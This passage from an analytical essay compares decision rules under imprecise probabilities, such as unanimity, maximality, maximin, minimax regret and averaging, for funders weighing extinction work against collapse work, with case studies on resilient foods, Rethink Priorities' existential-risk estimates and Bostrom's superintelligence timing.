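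Both models are open to objections. Parents who lose a child may have another, so saving a child may add fewer descendants than the first model implies. A larger population might also use up resources faster or raise the risk of extinction. And a fixed growth rate is reasonable for a few generations but strange for a million years, since a growing population would eventually run out of room and a shrinking one would disappear. If the future population depends instead on how many stars humanity settles, as in Tarsney's main scenario, an extra 200 people today would barely change its size, whereas preventing extinction would still save all of it.

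## Choosing when the estimates do not agree

A funder who has varied her inputs and tried several kinds of model may still have estimates that rank her options differently. Robust decision-making can show her the conditions in which each option fails, but she still has to decide how to spend the money. Suppose she takes the six published sets of inputs to the seven-state chain as her set of estimates and rules none of them out. She wants to know whether to fund work on preventing extinction or on preventing a preindustrial collapse.

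Suppose a dollar of collapse work reduces the probability of collapse k times as much as a dollar of extinction work reduces the probability of extinction. As before, collapse work is better on a given estimate if k times the loss from collapse, divided by the loss from extinction, is more than 1.

| Inputs | Chance of success from the present | Loss from a preindustrial collapse | Relative cost of collapse | Collapse work is better if k is above |
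|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 49 |
| Potsdam 1 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 6 |
| Hoeijmakers | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Arepo | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Looi | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Potsdam 2 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

### Requiring every estimate to agree

The strictest rule is unanimity. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, the economist Truman Bewley (2002) treats one option as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every probability distribution in the set. He builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Standard decision theory assumes that a rational person can compare any two options. Bewley drops that assumption and proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy the remaining assumptions chooses as if applying the unanimity rule to a set of distributions.

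Extinction work is better on all six estimates only if k is below about 1.04, and collapse work is better on all six only if k is above about 49. Between those figures, the funder has no ranking. Adding every weighted average of the six estimates to the set wouldn't change this, since an option that is better on all six is also better on any weighted average of them.

Each limit depends on one person's estimates. Without Grilo's, the upper limit falls from 49 to about 6, and without Potsdam 2's, the lower limit rises to about 1.7. Adding people can widen the gap but cannot narrow it. If a seventh person thought that a collapse would do no long-run harm, no value of k would be high enough for collapse work to win. Requiring unanimity therefore gives everyone in the set a veto, including someone who filled in the form carelessly. A funder can reasonably exclude an estimate because it contains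 a mistake, but if she excludes it because it blocks a ranking, she is assuming the answer she wants.

Bewley also suggests that when the estimates disagree, a person should keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better on every estimate. He calls this inertia, and thinks it explains why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If each had a single probability for an event and the two differed, some bet would look favourable to both. With sets of probabilities and inertia, they bet only if one person's lowest probability is higher than the other's highest.

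Inertia also answers a common objection to incomplete preferences. Someone who chooses arbitrarily between options she can't compare might swap A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse version of A, losing a little each time she repeats the cycle. If she switches only when the new option is unanimously better, she will never complete such a cycle.

But inertia makes the choice depend on history. If k is 10, a foundation that already funds extinction work would continue, and so would one that already funds collapse work, even if both had read the same evidence and accepted the same six estimates. Bewley grants that rationality permits inertia but doesn't require it. He also accepts that critics may see the indeterminacy as a defect, though he suspects it is a real feature of how people decide.

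### Choosing without unanimity

Other rules let the funder choose even when no option is unanimously best. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several of them using bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. The table gives the paper's six bets descriptive names. The regret column shows the most expected payoff a person could lose by choosing each bet instead of the best one for the coin's true bias.

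| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| Weak tails bet | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| Heads bet with a penalty | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

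**Maximality** allows any option that no single rival beats under every probability. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a natural generalisation of maximising expected value and tentatively traces it to the economist Amartya Sen in 1970. Maximality rules out the weak tails bet, because the sure payment always has a higher expected payoff. It also rules out the heads bet with a penalty, because the plain heads bet always has a higher expected payoff. The other four options remain.

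Narrowing six options to four is not much help, and one of the four, the sure payment of 2.35, is questionable. Troffaes points out that a person could instead take the tails bet with probability 20% and the mixed bet with probability 80%, which gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias. A funder could get the same result by splitting her budget in those proportions, provided that a fifth of the money buys a fifth of the benefit.

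**E-admissibility** allows only options that are best on at least one probability in the set. The tails bet is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, the mixed bet is best between 40% and two-thirds, and the heads bet is best above that. The sure payment is never best, so the rule excludes it. Excluding it is sensible if the person can mix bets but harder to defend if she can't, because she may then take the heads bet, whose expected payoff could be as low as 1.12, but not a certain 2.35.

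With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. Under either rule, the funder may choose extinction work or collapse work at any k between 1.04 and 49.

Such freedom can cause trouble when choices come one after another. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Imprecise Probabilities" describes a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which someone is offered two bets on a coin she knows nothing about. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Either bet alone might have an expected payoff anywhere from −10 to 15, so she may refuse each one. But taking both guarantees her a profit of 5. Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, but later acknowledged that one kind of rule does. Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit refusing both, and show that the stricter rule has odd consequences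 elsewhere. The practical lesson for a funder is to compare whole portfolios of grants before refusing any single grant.

**Maximin** selects the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest, which here is the sure payment, at 2.35. Its expected payoff is 0.07 higher than the mixed bet's if the coin is as unfavourable as possible, and 0.35 lower if the coin is as favourable as possible. Someone who cares only about the worst case will accept this choice, but most people would want a reason to ignore the other cases.

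Maximin compares the worst estimate for each kind of grant. For extinction work, that is Looi's, where saving humanity secures only a 0.17 chance of success. For collapse work, it is Grilo's, where preventing a collapse adds only 0.02 to the chance of success. Collapse work therefore has the better worst case if k is above about 8.5. None of the six people would switch near that figure, because it combines Looi's estimate for extinction work with Grilo's for collapse work. Troffaes also notes that maximin usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance, so a definite answer from it is not evidence that anyone knows much.

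Comparing ranges causes a similar problem. Interval dominance rules out an option only if its highest expected payoff is below another option's lowest. It does not rule out the heads bet with a penalty, whose range overlaps with all the others, even though the plain heads bet is better at every probability from 28% to 70%. For the grants, interval dominance would select extinction work only if k were below about 0.4, whereas all six people already agree on it whenever k is below 1.04.

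**Minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, correctly compares the options at the same probability. For each probability, the analyst works out how far each option falls short of the best one, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. She again chooses the sure payment, which has a largest regret of 0.53, against 0.60 for the mixed bet. But if the tails bet is withdrawn, the largest regret falls to 0.10 for the mixed bet and only to 0.45 for the sure payment, so she switches to the mixed bet even though she would never have taken the tails bet.

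Between the two grants, minimax regret favours collapse work if k is above about 3.3. At that value, choosing extinction work would lead to as much regret on Potsdam 2's estimates as choosing collapse work would on Grilo's. Adding a third programme to the comparison could change this threshold, even if nobody funded it.

**Info-gap theory** starts from a best guess and a minimum acceptable result. The Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes an analyst who asks how wrong the data and models can be before the result falls below that minimum, then chooses the option that tolerates the largest error. A small change in the minimum can change her choice. Suppose her best guess for the coin is a 49% chance of heads. If she needs an expected payoff of at least 2.3, she chooses the sure payment, which always provides it, whereas the mixed bet falls short if the chance of heads is below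 30%. If she needs 2.4, she chooses the mixed bet, because the sure payment never reaches that amount and the mixed bet is the only option that does at 49%.

Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, objects that it examines values near a guess that is probably far from the truth. In the grants example, if k is 4, the two programmes tie at a relative cost of 0.25. Someone who starts from Arepo's estimate of 0.56 would find the case for collapse work robust, because the estimate would have to be more than 0.31 too high to reverse the ranking. But three of the other five estimates are below 0.25, and someone who started from one of those would prefer extinction work.

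Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues observe in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reduce to maximising expected value when the set contains just one distribution. These rules differ only because the funder declines to settle on a single distribution, so an obvious alternative is to average the distributions into one.

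### Averaging the estimates

The average relative cost of collapse across the six estimates is 0.41, so collapse work would be better if k were above about 2.4. The average is the easiest figure to calculate, but it isn't the expected value of anything the funder is buying.

Suppose she gives each estimate a one-in-six chance of being right. Averting a unit of extinction risk is then worth the average chance of success, 0.53, and averting a unit of collapse risk is worth the average loss, 0.17. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.32, so collapse work becomes the better choice when k is above about 3.2. At a k of 2.8, someone who averaged the relative costs would choose collapse work, even though extinction work has the higher expected value.

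The two answers differ because the relative cost does not show how much is at stake. Averaging the ratios counts Looi's 0.59 and Grilo's 0.02 equally. But if Looi is right, humanity will probably fail whatever the funder does, so neither programme is worth much. Preventing extinction is worth almost six times as much on Grilo's estimates as on Looi's. Averaging the values first weights each person's ratio in proportion to their estimate of humanity's chance of success, which is 31% for Grilo and 5% for Looi.

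Averaging each input separately would also be wrong, because people who are optimistic about recovery also tend to be optimistic about what follows, and separate averages ignore that connection. The six people's average chances are 0.73 for recovery, 0.42 for success after recovery, and 0.53 for success from the present. Putting these into the formula gives a relative cost of 0.42.

| What the analyst averages | Relative cost | Collapse work is better if k is above |
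|---|---|---|
| The six relative costs | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Each input separately | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| The six relative costs, by geometric mean | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| The worth of each programme | 0.32 | 3.2 |

Grilo and Arepo discussed the geometric mean in the third row (the sixth root of the product of the six figures) in the comments under Arepo's 2024 post. Grilo puts the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Arepo said he was very sceptical of single figures for events we know almost nothing about. Grilo replied that his upper estimates couldn't be much higher than his central ones. If the mean of someone's possible values for a probability is 10^(−10), there can't be a 10% chance that the true value is above 10^(−9), because that alone would bring the mean above 10^(−10).

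Arepo answered that he wouldn't use an arithmetic mean for unknown probabilities. He preferred a geometric mean, or a model of the whole distribution, and didn't think either should limit how high the upper estimates could go. Grilo agreed that geometric means are usually better for combining different people's forecasts. But he said that once someone has combined them into a single distribution, they should act on its arithmetic mean.

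Grilo is right about the last step. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion, the chance of disaster is about 1 in 200, and the geometric mean, 1 in 10 million, badly understates it. But his argument doesn't show that his figure for nuclear war is reliable. He obtained that figure with a geometric mean, which can be far below the arithmetic mean, so his tenfold limit applies only if he has already justified treating the result as the mean. Arepo's preference brings back the veto, because if one person in a group puts a probability at zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others think.

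Averaging always produces an answer, and the four averages in the table differ far less than the limits of 1.04 and 49. But the weights are also guesses. If the funder gave Grilo half the weight and shared the rest equally among the other five, the switch would move from 3.2 to 6.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone who acts on a weighted average no longer really has imprecise probabilities, since she can compare any two options. The philosopher Jon Williamson thinks this is how it should be. He argues that if a single probability is too precise, then so is a set with sharp edges, and a set of sets after that, so one might as well stop at the single probability. The encyclopedia replies that we should use the simplest description that works, and that a single probability can't describe someone who is suspending judgement.

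Averaging also makes the result depend again on V, the value of long-run success. Each person's V cancels under unanimity, but not in an average across people who disagree about it. If Looi thought success was worth ten times as much as the other five do, the switch would fall from 3.2 to about 2.5. Someone who believes in a vast enough future can dominate the average even with very little weight, as the tiny chance of Dyson spheres can in Tarsney's model.

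### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that the six estimates cover the ways the grants might affect the long run. In an earlier paper, *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves asks what to do about the effects that nobody can foresee. Delaying a stranger in the street will change whom she meets, and eventually who is born. The delay might cause a future dictator to be born or prevent it. We have no more reason to expect one than the other, so Greaves thinks we can ignore both possibilities. She calls this situation simple cluelessness.

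In complex cluelessness, we have reasons for and against an action but no way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives in a poor country affects its population, economy and politics, and one can argue at length about whether those effects are good. The arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical, so they may not cancel out.

In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied maximality to the choice between giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The bed nets do much more good directly, but their indirect effects over the coming centuries could be far larger, and could be good or bad. If the donor's set includes some estimates on which those effects favour Make-A-Wish, maximality allows her to give to either, and with a wide enough set it would leave almost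 all options unranked.

When k is 1, all six people prefer extinction work. If each grant lowers its own risk by 1 in 10,000, then on Arepo's inputs extinction work raises humanity's chance of success by about 1 in 43,000 more than collapse work does. An effect missing from the chain could easily be that large. Denkenberger, for instance, once modelled the long-run harm of nuclear war only through recovery from collapse. He later decided that a war could also make global totalitarianism more likely or lead to worse values in advanced AI, and switched to estimating the overall loss. If the funder can't rule out that such effects favour collapse work by 1 in 43,000, the ranking is no longer unanimous.

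Anthony DiGiovanni extended the argument in a 2025 series of forum posts. He argued that the difficulty comes partly from unawareness, meaning that people haven't thought of many possible consequences, or understand them only vaguely, and so can't assign them probabilities. He concluded that someone trying to do the most good impartially should often suspend judgement about which of two strategies is better. Adding more states to a model wouldn't answer his argument, because nobody can add a state they haven't thought of.

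One way to resist this conclusion is to question how wide the set of probabilities should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a problem called belief inertia (unrelated to Bewley's inertia). Suppose someone is considering two theories, and evidence appears that is nine times as likely if the first is true as if the second is. If her probability for the first theory ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, it now ranges from 0.5 to about 0.99. But if it ranged from 0 to 1, it still does, and no amount of such evidence will narrow it. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that nobody should be in that state. Someone whose set is too wide to rank any options may therefore also be unable to learn from evidence. This argument is of limited help, though, because a range from 0.01 to 0.99 can narrow with evidence and is still wide enough to block most comparisons, and evidence about the distant future hardly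 ever arrives.

A funder can also look for options that share their unforeseen effects. Two ways of reducing the same risk of nuclear war probably have similar effects on politics a thousand years from now, so most of the effects she can't foresee cancel out when she compares them. Buying bed nets and granting wishes have much less in common, as do work on extinction and work on collapse. It is therefore easier to choose between programmes within a field than between fields.

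A donor can also accept that the estimates don't rank her options. Williamson complains that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, being able to represent options as incomparable is one of the reasons for using them. A donor who can't rank two charities by their distant effects may still choose one for another reason, such as that it keeps its promises to people alive today, but she can't claim that the far future requires that choice.

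### If the future might be bad

So far, we have assumed that V is positive, though its size is unknown. If V were negative, so that an interstellar civilisation would contain more suffering than happiness, the funder would want to lower the chance of reaching it, and every ranking based on long-run success would reverse. Arepo's calculators don't cover this case, and he says that anyone who expects the future to be bad on balance will probably find them irrelevant.

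In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kruus (2025) argues that we may have no idea whether the long-run future will be good or bad. Human lives have improved, and people now care about a wider range of others, but forecasts quickly lose accuracy. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, predictions fell towards chance within about five years, while arguments for protecting the far future rely on lives being good for 100 million years or more. Kruus concludes that complete ignorance is at least plausible. In that case, for every possible utopia there is an equally likely dystopia, and the expected value of the long-run future is zero.

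He tests how this would change a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion on healthcare systems to reduce the risk of extinction from disease by 1% of its current level. They assumed that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of life. If the distant future is given no weight, only the eight billion people now alive matter. At 50 years each, the loss is 4 × 10^11 years, so every year of life saved costs 25,000 times as much. In five of the six versions of the estimate, the programme then costs more per year of life saved than the best global health charities, which spend about $100.

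This depends on the balance being exact. Kruus spreads the possibilities evenly between a future in which all the extra years are good and one in which all are bad. If the chance that the good years outnumber the bad ones is 50.1% instead of 50%, the expected gain from the long-run future is roughly:

(0.501 − 0.499) × 0.5 × 10^16 = 10^13 years

That is 25 times as much as everything at stake for people now alive. Kruus finds that if the future has a 50.1% chance of being good, the programme beats the best charities on four of the six versions. How far the chance must exceed 50% depends on how many people the future will contain. With the largest populations he considers, an excess of about one part in a quadrillion would make the future astronomically valuable. With some smaller projections, even certainty that the future will be good wouldn't be enough.

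He regards the result as reassuring for anyone who isn't completely ignorant. But by the same arithmetic, at 49.9% the long-run future is worth −10^13 years, and preventing extinction does 25 times as much expected harm in the long run as it does good for the people it saves. It's hard to believe that anyone could tell 50.1% from 49.9% on a question like this.

One reason to think the future will be good is that people generally try to make their own lives go well, and few pursue misery for its own sake. Kruus replies that most future minds may not be human. Many writers on animal welfare think that wild and farmed animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and digital minds could be more numerous than either. Both sides have real arguments based on different kinds of evidence, so this looks like Greaves's complex cluelessness rather than simple cluelessness. An estimate of exactly 50% is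 then oddly precise for someone who claims to know nothing, and a set of estimates that includes both 49.9% and 50.1% would describe that person's view better.

With such a set, we cannot rank any of the options by their long-run effects alone if we require all the estimates to agree. If k is 100, for example, collapse work is better than extinction work on all six estimates when V is positive, but when V is negative it does more harm on all six, and doing nothing is better than both. The limits of 1.04 and 49 no longer apply, because no value of k is low or high enough to make the estimates agree.

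A funder who accepts Kruus's exact balance has an easier choice. Because the long run is then worth zero in expectation, only people now alive count, and the relative harm of collapse is roughly the share of them it would kill. If a collapse would kill 90% of people, collapse work is better whenever k is above about 1.1. If it would kill half, the threshold is 2. Grilo and Potsdam 2 could then agree, even if their assumptions about rebuilding differed.

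The case for programmes that try to make the future better, as opposed to more likely, doesn't depend on V being positive. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill make this point about work on AI. If AI could lock in a civilisation that will last a very long time either way, then improving that civilisation is worthwhile even if it would still be worse than no civilisation at all. Kruus accepts the argument but suspects that such improvements are harder to achieve, or make permanent, than improvements in the near term. The seven-state chain can't be used to compare the two kinds of improvement, because it gives every interstellar future the same value.

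## What happened when rival programmes were ranked

The extinction and collapse programmes compared so far were hypothetical. Several researchers have estimated the value of real programmes and reported how robust their rankings are. Some of these rankings are quite robust, but often only for a narrower question than a funder would want to ask.

### Resilient foods against AI safety

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could put enough smoke into the upper atmosphere to block the sun for five to ten years. Resilient foods need little or no sunlight. They include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares preparing such foods with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence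 (AGI), which is AI that can do every task at least as well as people can. The food programme would pay for research, pilot plants and plans, but not stockpiles.

Both programmes are measured by the share of humanity's long-run potential that a dollar protects, so the size of that potential cancels out when they are compared. For AI, the calculation starts with a risk of about 5%. Doubling the work of an expected 500 safety researchers would avert a further 3% of the bad outcomes, and each recruit brings in 1.3 others on average. Multiplying these averages gives an improvement in humanity's prospects of about 1 part in 100,000 for each extra recruit. A career costs $6 million.

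There are two sets of inputs for food. Denkenberger chose the first, drawing partly on a survey by his organisation, ALLFED. Eight of the 32 researchers who received the survey answered it. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED. Anders Sandberg, another co-author, supplied the second set himself. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
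|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.006%–2% | 0.02%–1.5% |
| Long-run potential lost in such a war | 1%–90% | 5%–10% |
| Long-run potential lost if food production suddenly falls by 10% | 0.03%–40% | 0.001%–0.1% |
| Share of the war's long-run harm that preparation prevents | 3%–90% | 10%–50% |
| Cost of preparation | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |

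The second row is close to the relative cost of collapse, and people disagree about it too. The survey's average answer was 42%, while Sandberg's average was 7%.

Denkenberger and colleagues drew 32,000 samples from each set. They assumed logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Less than $1 million had gone into resilient foods, so the next dollar looked far more valuable than the 100 millionth. Each lead in the table is the average value of a dollar spent on resilient foods divided by the average value of a dollar spent on AI safety.

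| Dollar spent on food | Draws in which food wins, survey | Draws in which food wins, Sandberg | Lead, survey | Lead, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next one, in 2022 | 98% | 99% | 400 | 100 |
| Average over the programme | 92% | 97% | 20 | 10 |
| The 100 millionth | 84% | 93% | 6 | 4 |

With Sandberg's inputs, food has a smaller lead but comes out ahead in a larger share of the draws, because his ranges are narrower. A high percentage can therefore reflect either a large lead or confidence about the inputs.

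The two models' results also agree for different reasons. In the survey model, about half of the programme's value comes from milder food shocks, such as several harvests failing at once. In Sandberg's model, those shocks contribute around a hundredth as much as nuclear war does. If milder shocks turned out to do no long-run harm, the survey model's estimate would fall by about half and Sandberg's would barely change.

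The comparison adds a dollar for AI to an expected $3 billion, whereas the first dollars for food go to a field with almost no funding. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that AI is the more important risk but argue that food is much more neglected. The ranking is largely due to that difference in neglect.

### Counting the inputs that have to be wrong

To test the ranking, Denkenberger and colleagues set the food inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges, a few at a time, until AI safety ranked higher. For the next dollar spent, they had to change three inputs in the survey model and five in Sandberg's. They called the result robust within the model's assumptions.

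The three steps can be approximated by hand. Food starts with a lead of 400. Making milder shocks almost harmless removes about half of it, leaving 200. Cutting the yearly chance of war from about 0.6% to 0.0048% divides the remaining lead by 125, leaving 1.6. If preparation then prevents 3% of the war's harm instead of 30%, the lead falls to 0.16, not far from the published 0.22.

If each of the three inputs had an independent 5% chance of being that bad, all three would be that bad only one time in 8,000. Food loses more often than that, in 2% (one in 50) of the survey model's draws, because moderately bad values for several inputs can have the same combined effect and because the AI inputs also vary. (The two tests differ slightly, since one compares averages and the other counts draws.) The inputs may not be independent either, since someone who thinks civilisation is resilient will expect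 both nuclear war and milder shocks to do little lasting harm.

The test also applies only to the next dollar. By the 100 millionth dollar, food leads by a factor of 6 in the survey model, and two pessimistic inputs reverse that lead. Assuming milder shocks do no harm lowers the factor to 3, and then assuming preparation is a tenth as effective lowers it to about 0.3, which puts food behind. In Sandberg's model the factor is 4, and the lowest chance of war alone reduces it to about 0.2. So the claim that three to five inputs must all be wrong to reverse the ranking is true of the first million dollars but not of the whole programme, which is what a funder would be asked to support.

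Denkenberger and colleagues did not vary the AI inputs in this test because they had adapted that half of the model from earlier work. The most doubtful of these inputs is the share of bad outcomes that doubling the research would avert, which they put at 3%. At the 100 millionth dollar, the two programmes tie if that share is 18% in the survey model or 12% in Sandberg's. The range they used stops at 10%, so even its upper end does not reverse the ranking in either model, though it comes close in Sandberg's.

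*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by the same four researchers, makes a similar comparison for disasters that knock out electricity. AI safety overtook preparation only when they changed four inputs in one model or seven in the other, so this ranking looks even more robust by that count. Yet their confidence that spending about $40 million on preparation would beat AI safety ranged from 50%, no better than chance, to 88%. The number of pessimistic inputs needed to reverse a ranking evidently isn't a reliable measure of how likely the ranking is to be right.

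### What reviewers said, and what has changed

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, asked three people to assess the food paper. They gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Alex Bates (2023) gave the lowest score and raised the most detailed objections, in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*.

Bates objected that the paper never compares either programme with doing nothing. A weak case for AI safety would make a mediocre food programme look excellent, and the food programme could even do net harm and still rank above AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues had argued that harmful side effects were no more likely for one programme than for the other. That may support the ranking, but it doesn't show that either programme is better than doing nothing.

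Replies posted under *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* answer a request for an absolute estimate with a figure of 500 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk per billion dollars. They derive this from a figure of 2 × 10^(−10) per dollar, which would actually give 2,000. They compare the 500 with a published figure of 0.05 basis points for the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy. An estimate ten thousand times better than a major funder's last dollar is a reason to check the inputs again.

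Bates also thought it absurd that $86 million could prevent some 40% of the harm from a nuclear war. The plan seemed to assume that supply chains would survive and that someone would already have a working way to produce the food. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had raised their own estimate. At the 100 millionth dollar, food loses its lead if the programme costs about six times as much in the survey model, or four times as much in Sandberg's. Even with those increases, food would easily keep its lead for the first dollars spent.

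His other main complaint was that the paper doesn't discount future benefits. Discounting would greatly reduce the value of both programmes, but it would affect their ranking less, because both values would shrink by about the same factor, provided most of what is at stake still comes after the catastrophes.

The paper is now four years old, and expectations about AI affect its results in two ways. Denkenberger and colleagues noted that AGI would cut short the usefulness of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing better ways to survive. They still assumed that preparation would stay useful for an average of about 20 years in the survey model and 75 in Sandberg's. Many people also put the AI risk well above 5%; for example, the median concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise ended at 20%. The table shows roughly how each view changes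 the lead of resilient foods, assuming their value is proportional to their years of use.

| Assumption | Next dollar, survey | Next dollar, Sandberg | 100 millionth, survey | 100 millionth, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 400 | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| AGI ends the benefit after 10 years | 200 | 13 | 3 | 0.5 |
| AI risk is 20% | 110 | 27 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Both | 54 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it very dangerous should still have wanted to fund the first few plans for feeding people without sunlight, but not the whole programme ahead of AI safety. Even the next-dollar columns are for 2022, when the field had received less than $1 million. On the logarithmic assumption, the next dollar is worth a tenth as much at a total of $10 million as at $1 million.

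### Existential risk against bed nets and hens

In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked whether work on existential risk would still look good to someone who ignores the distant future. Its report counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years and assumes that the population and quality of life stay near today's levels or rise slightly. It compares this work with bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, campaigns to free hens from cages, and two programmes for farmed shrimp.

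Nobody knows how much risk a given sum removes, so the report sets out 12 scenarios for a $100 million project. Each one specifies the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the reduction in risk if it is, and the size of the increase if the project backfires. The expected reduction is:

chance of an effect × (chance it is good × reduction − chance it is bad × increase)

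In scenario 4, for instance, the project has a 90% chance of having an effect and a 90% chance that the effect is good. A good effect removes about 2 basis points of risk per billion dollars, and a backfire adds about 0.3 times as much, or 0.6. The expected reduction is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.6), or about 1.6 basis points. Scenario 3 changes only the chance that the effect is good, from 90% to 55%, and the expected reduction falls by half.

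The report calls scenarios 10 to 12 implausible because they remove 50 to 1,000 basis points of risk per billion dollars when they succeed. Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate for resilient foods, 500 basis points per billion, falls within that range. Either they had found an extraordinary opportunity or one of the two groups was badly wrong about how much risk money can remove.

The other nine scenarios are worth between 13 and 844 years of healthy human life per $1,000. The table compares them with the alternatives. The value of the alternatives that help animals depends on welfare range, which is how intensely an animal can feel compared with a human. Rethink Priorities' own estimates average 0.29 for hens and 0.44 for shrimp, if they are sentient. The low estimates are 0.01 to 0.04 for hens and 0.001 to 0.01 for shrimp.

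| Alternative | Worth per $1,000 | Scenarios in which existential-risk work is better | Scenarios in which it is at least ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 19.1 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low welfare range | 73 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' range | 1,132 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Cleaner water for shrimp, low welfare range | 18.5 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
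| Cleaner water for shrimp, Rethink Priorities' range | 1,471 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Rethink Priorities treats two programmes as comparable unless one is at least ten times better, because the estimates are rough. By that standard, existential-risk work clearly beats bed nets in only five of the nine scenarios. The scenarios are only examples, so the counts aren't probabilities.

Whether reducing existential risk ranks above helping hens depends partly on what chickens' minds are like, which research on existential risk can't settle. Its ranking against bed nets depends on how much risk a dollar removes, and the two tie at roughly 0.17 basis points per billion dollars. The figure for Open Philanthropy's last dollar is lower, at 0.05, so someone who accepted it and cared only about the next few generations should buy bed nets instead.

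Attitudes to risk also change the order. Scenarios 4 and 5 are worth almost the same on average, 188 and 200 years per $1,000. Scenario 5 removes about twice as much risk when it works, but it has a 45% chance of backfiring if it has any effect, against 10% for scenario 4. If a donor is even slightly averse to her money changing nothing or doing harm, and so gives those outcomes extra weight, scenario 5 becomes worse than doing nothing, while scenario 4 is still worthwhile. Every other scenario with a 45% chance of backfiring also becomes worse than doing nothing.

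This attitude is very demanding, because a $100 million project that removes 2 basis points per billion dollars has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and will almost certainly appear to have achieved nothing. Rethink Priorities therefore tried a second version, in which lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as an achievement whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. Projects that are likely to work and unlikely to backfire do well under that version. Whether a cautious donor should support existential-risk work thus depends on whether she wants to be confident of preventing a catastrophe or only of making one less likely.

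The time limit matters more than any of these attitudes. The published results imply that about 1.2 trillion years of life are at stake (eight billion people for 150 years). If only people alive today count, and each has 40 years left, the total falls to about a quarter of that, and scenario 2 drops below bed nets. If the limit were 1,500 years, and humanity would otherwise last that long, the total would be ten times as large. Scenarios 4 to 9 would then beat cage-free campaigns even with Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges.

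A longer time limit raises the estimate for only one side of the comparison because the report assumes that bed nets and cage-free campaigns have no long-run effects. That assumption is reasonable with a 150-year limit but becomes a large one with a longer limit, since Alexandrie and Eden's population models show how saving children might have permanent effects too.

The report is also inconsistent about animals. It counts the suffering of hens when it values cage-free campaigns but ignores animals when it values human survival. Someone who accepts the higher welfare ranges also has to consider the hens and shrimp that surviving humans would farm. If those animals' lives are bad enough, preventing human extinction could have negative value.

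### When to launch a superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launch dates rather than programmes. He asks which launch date people now alive should prefer for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, given that it might cure ageing or kill everyone. He likens the choice to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when:

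(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

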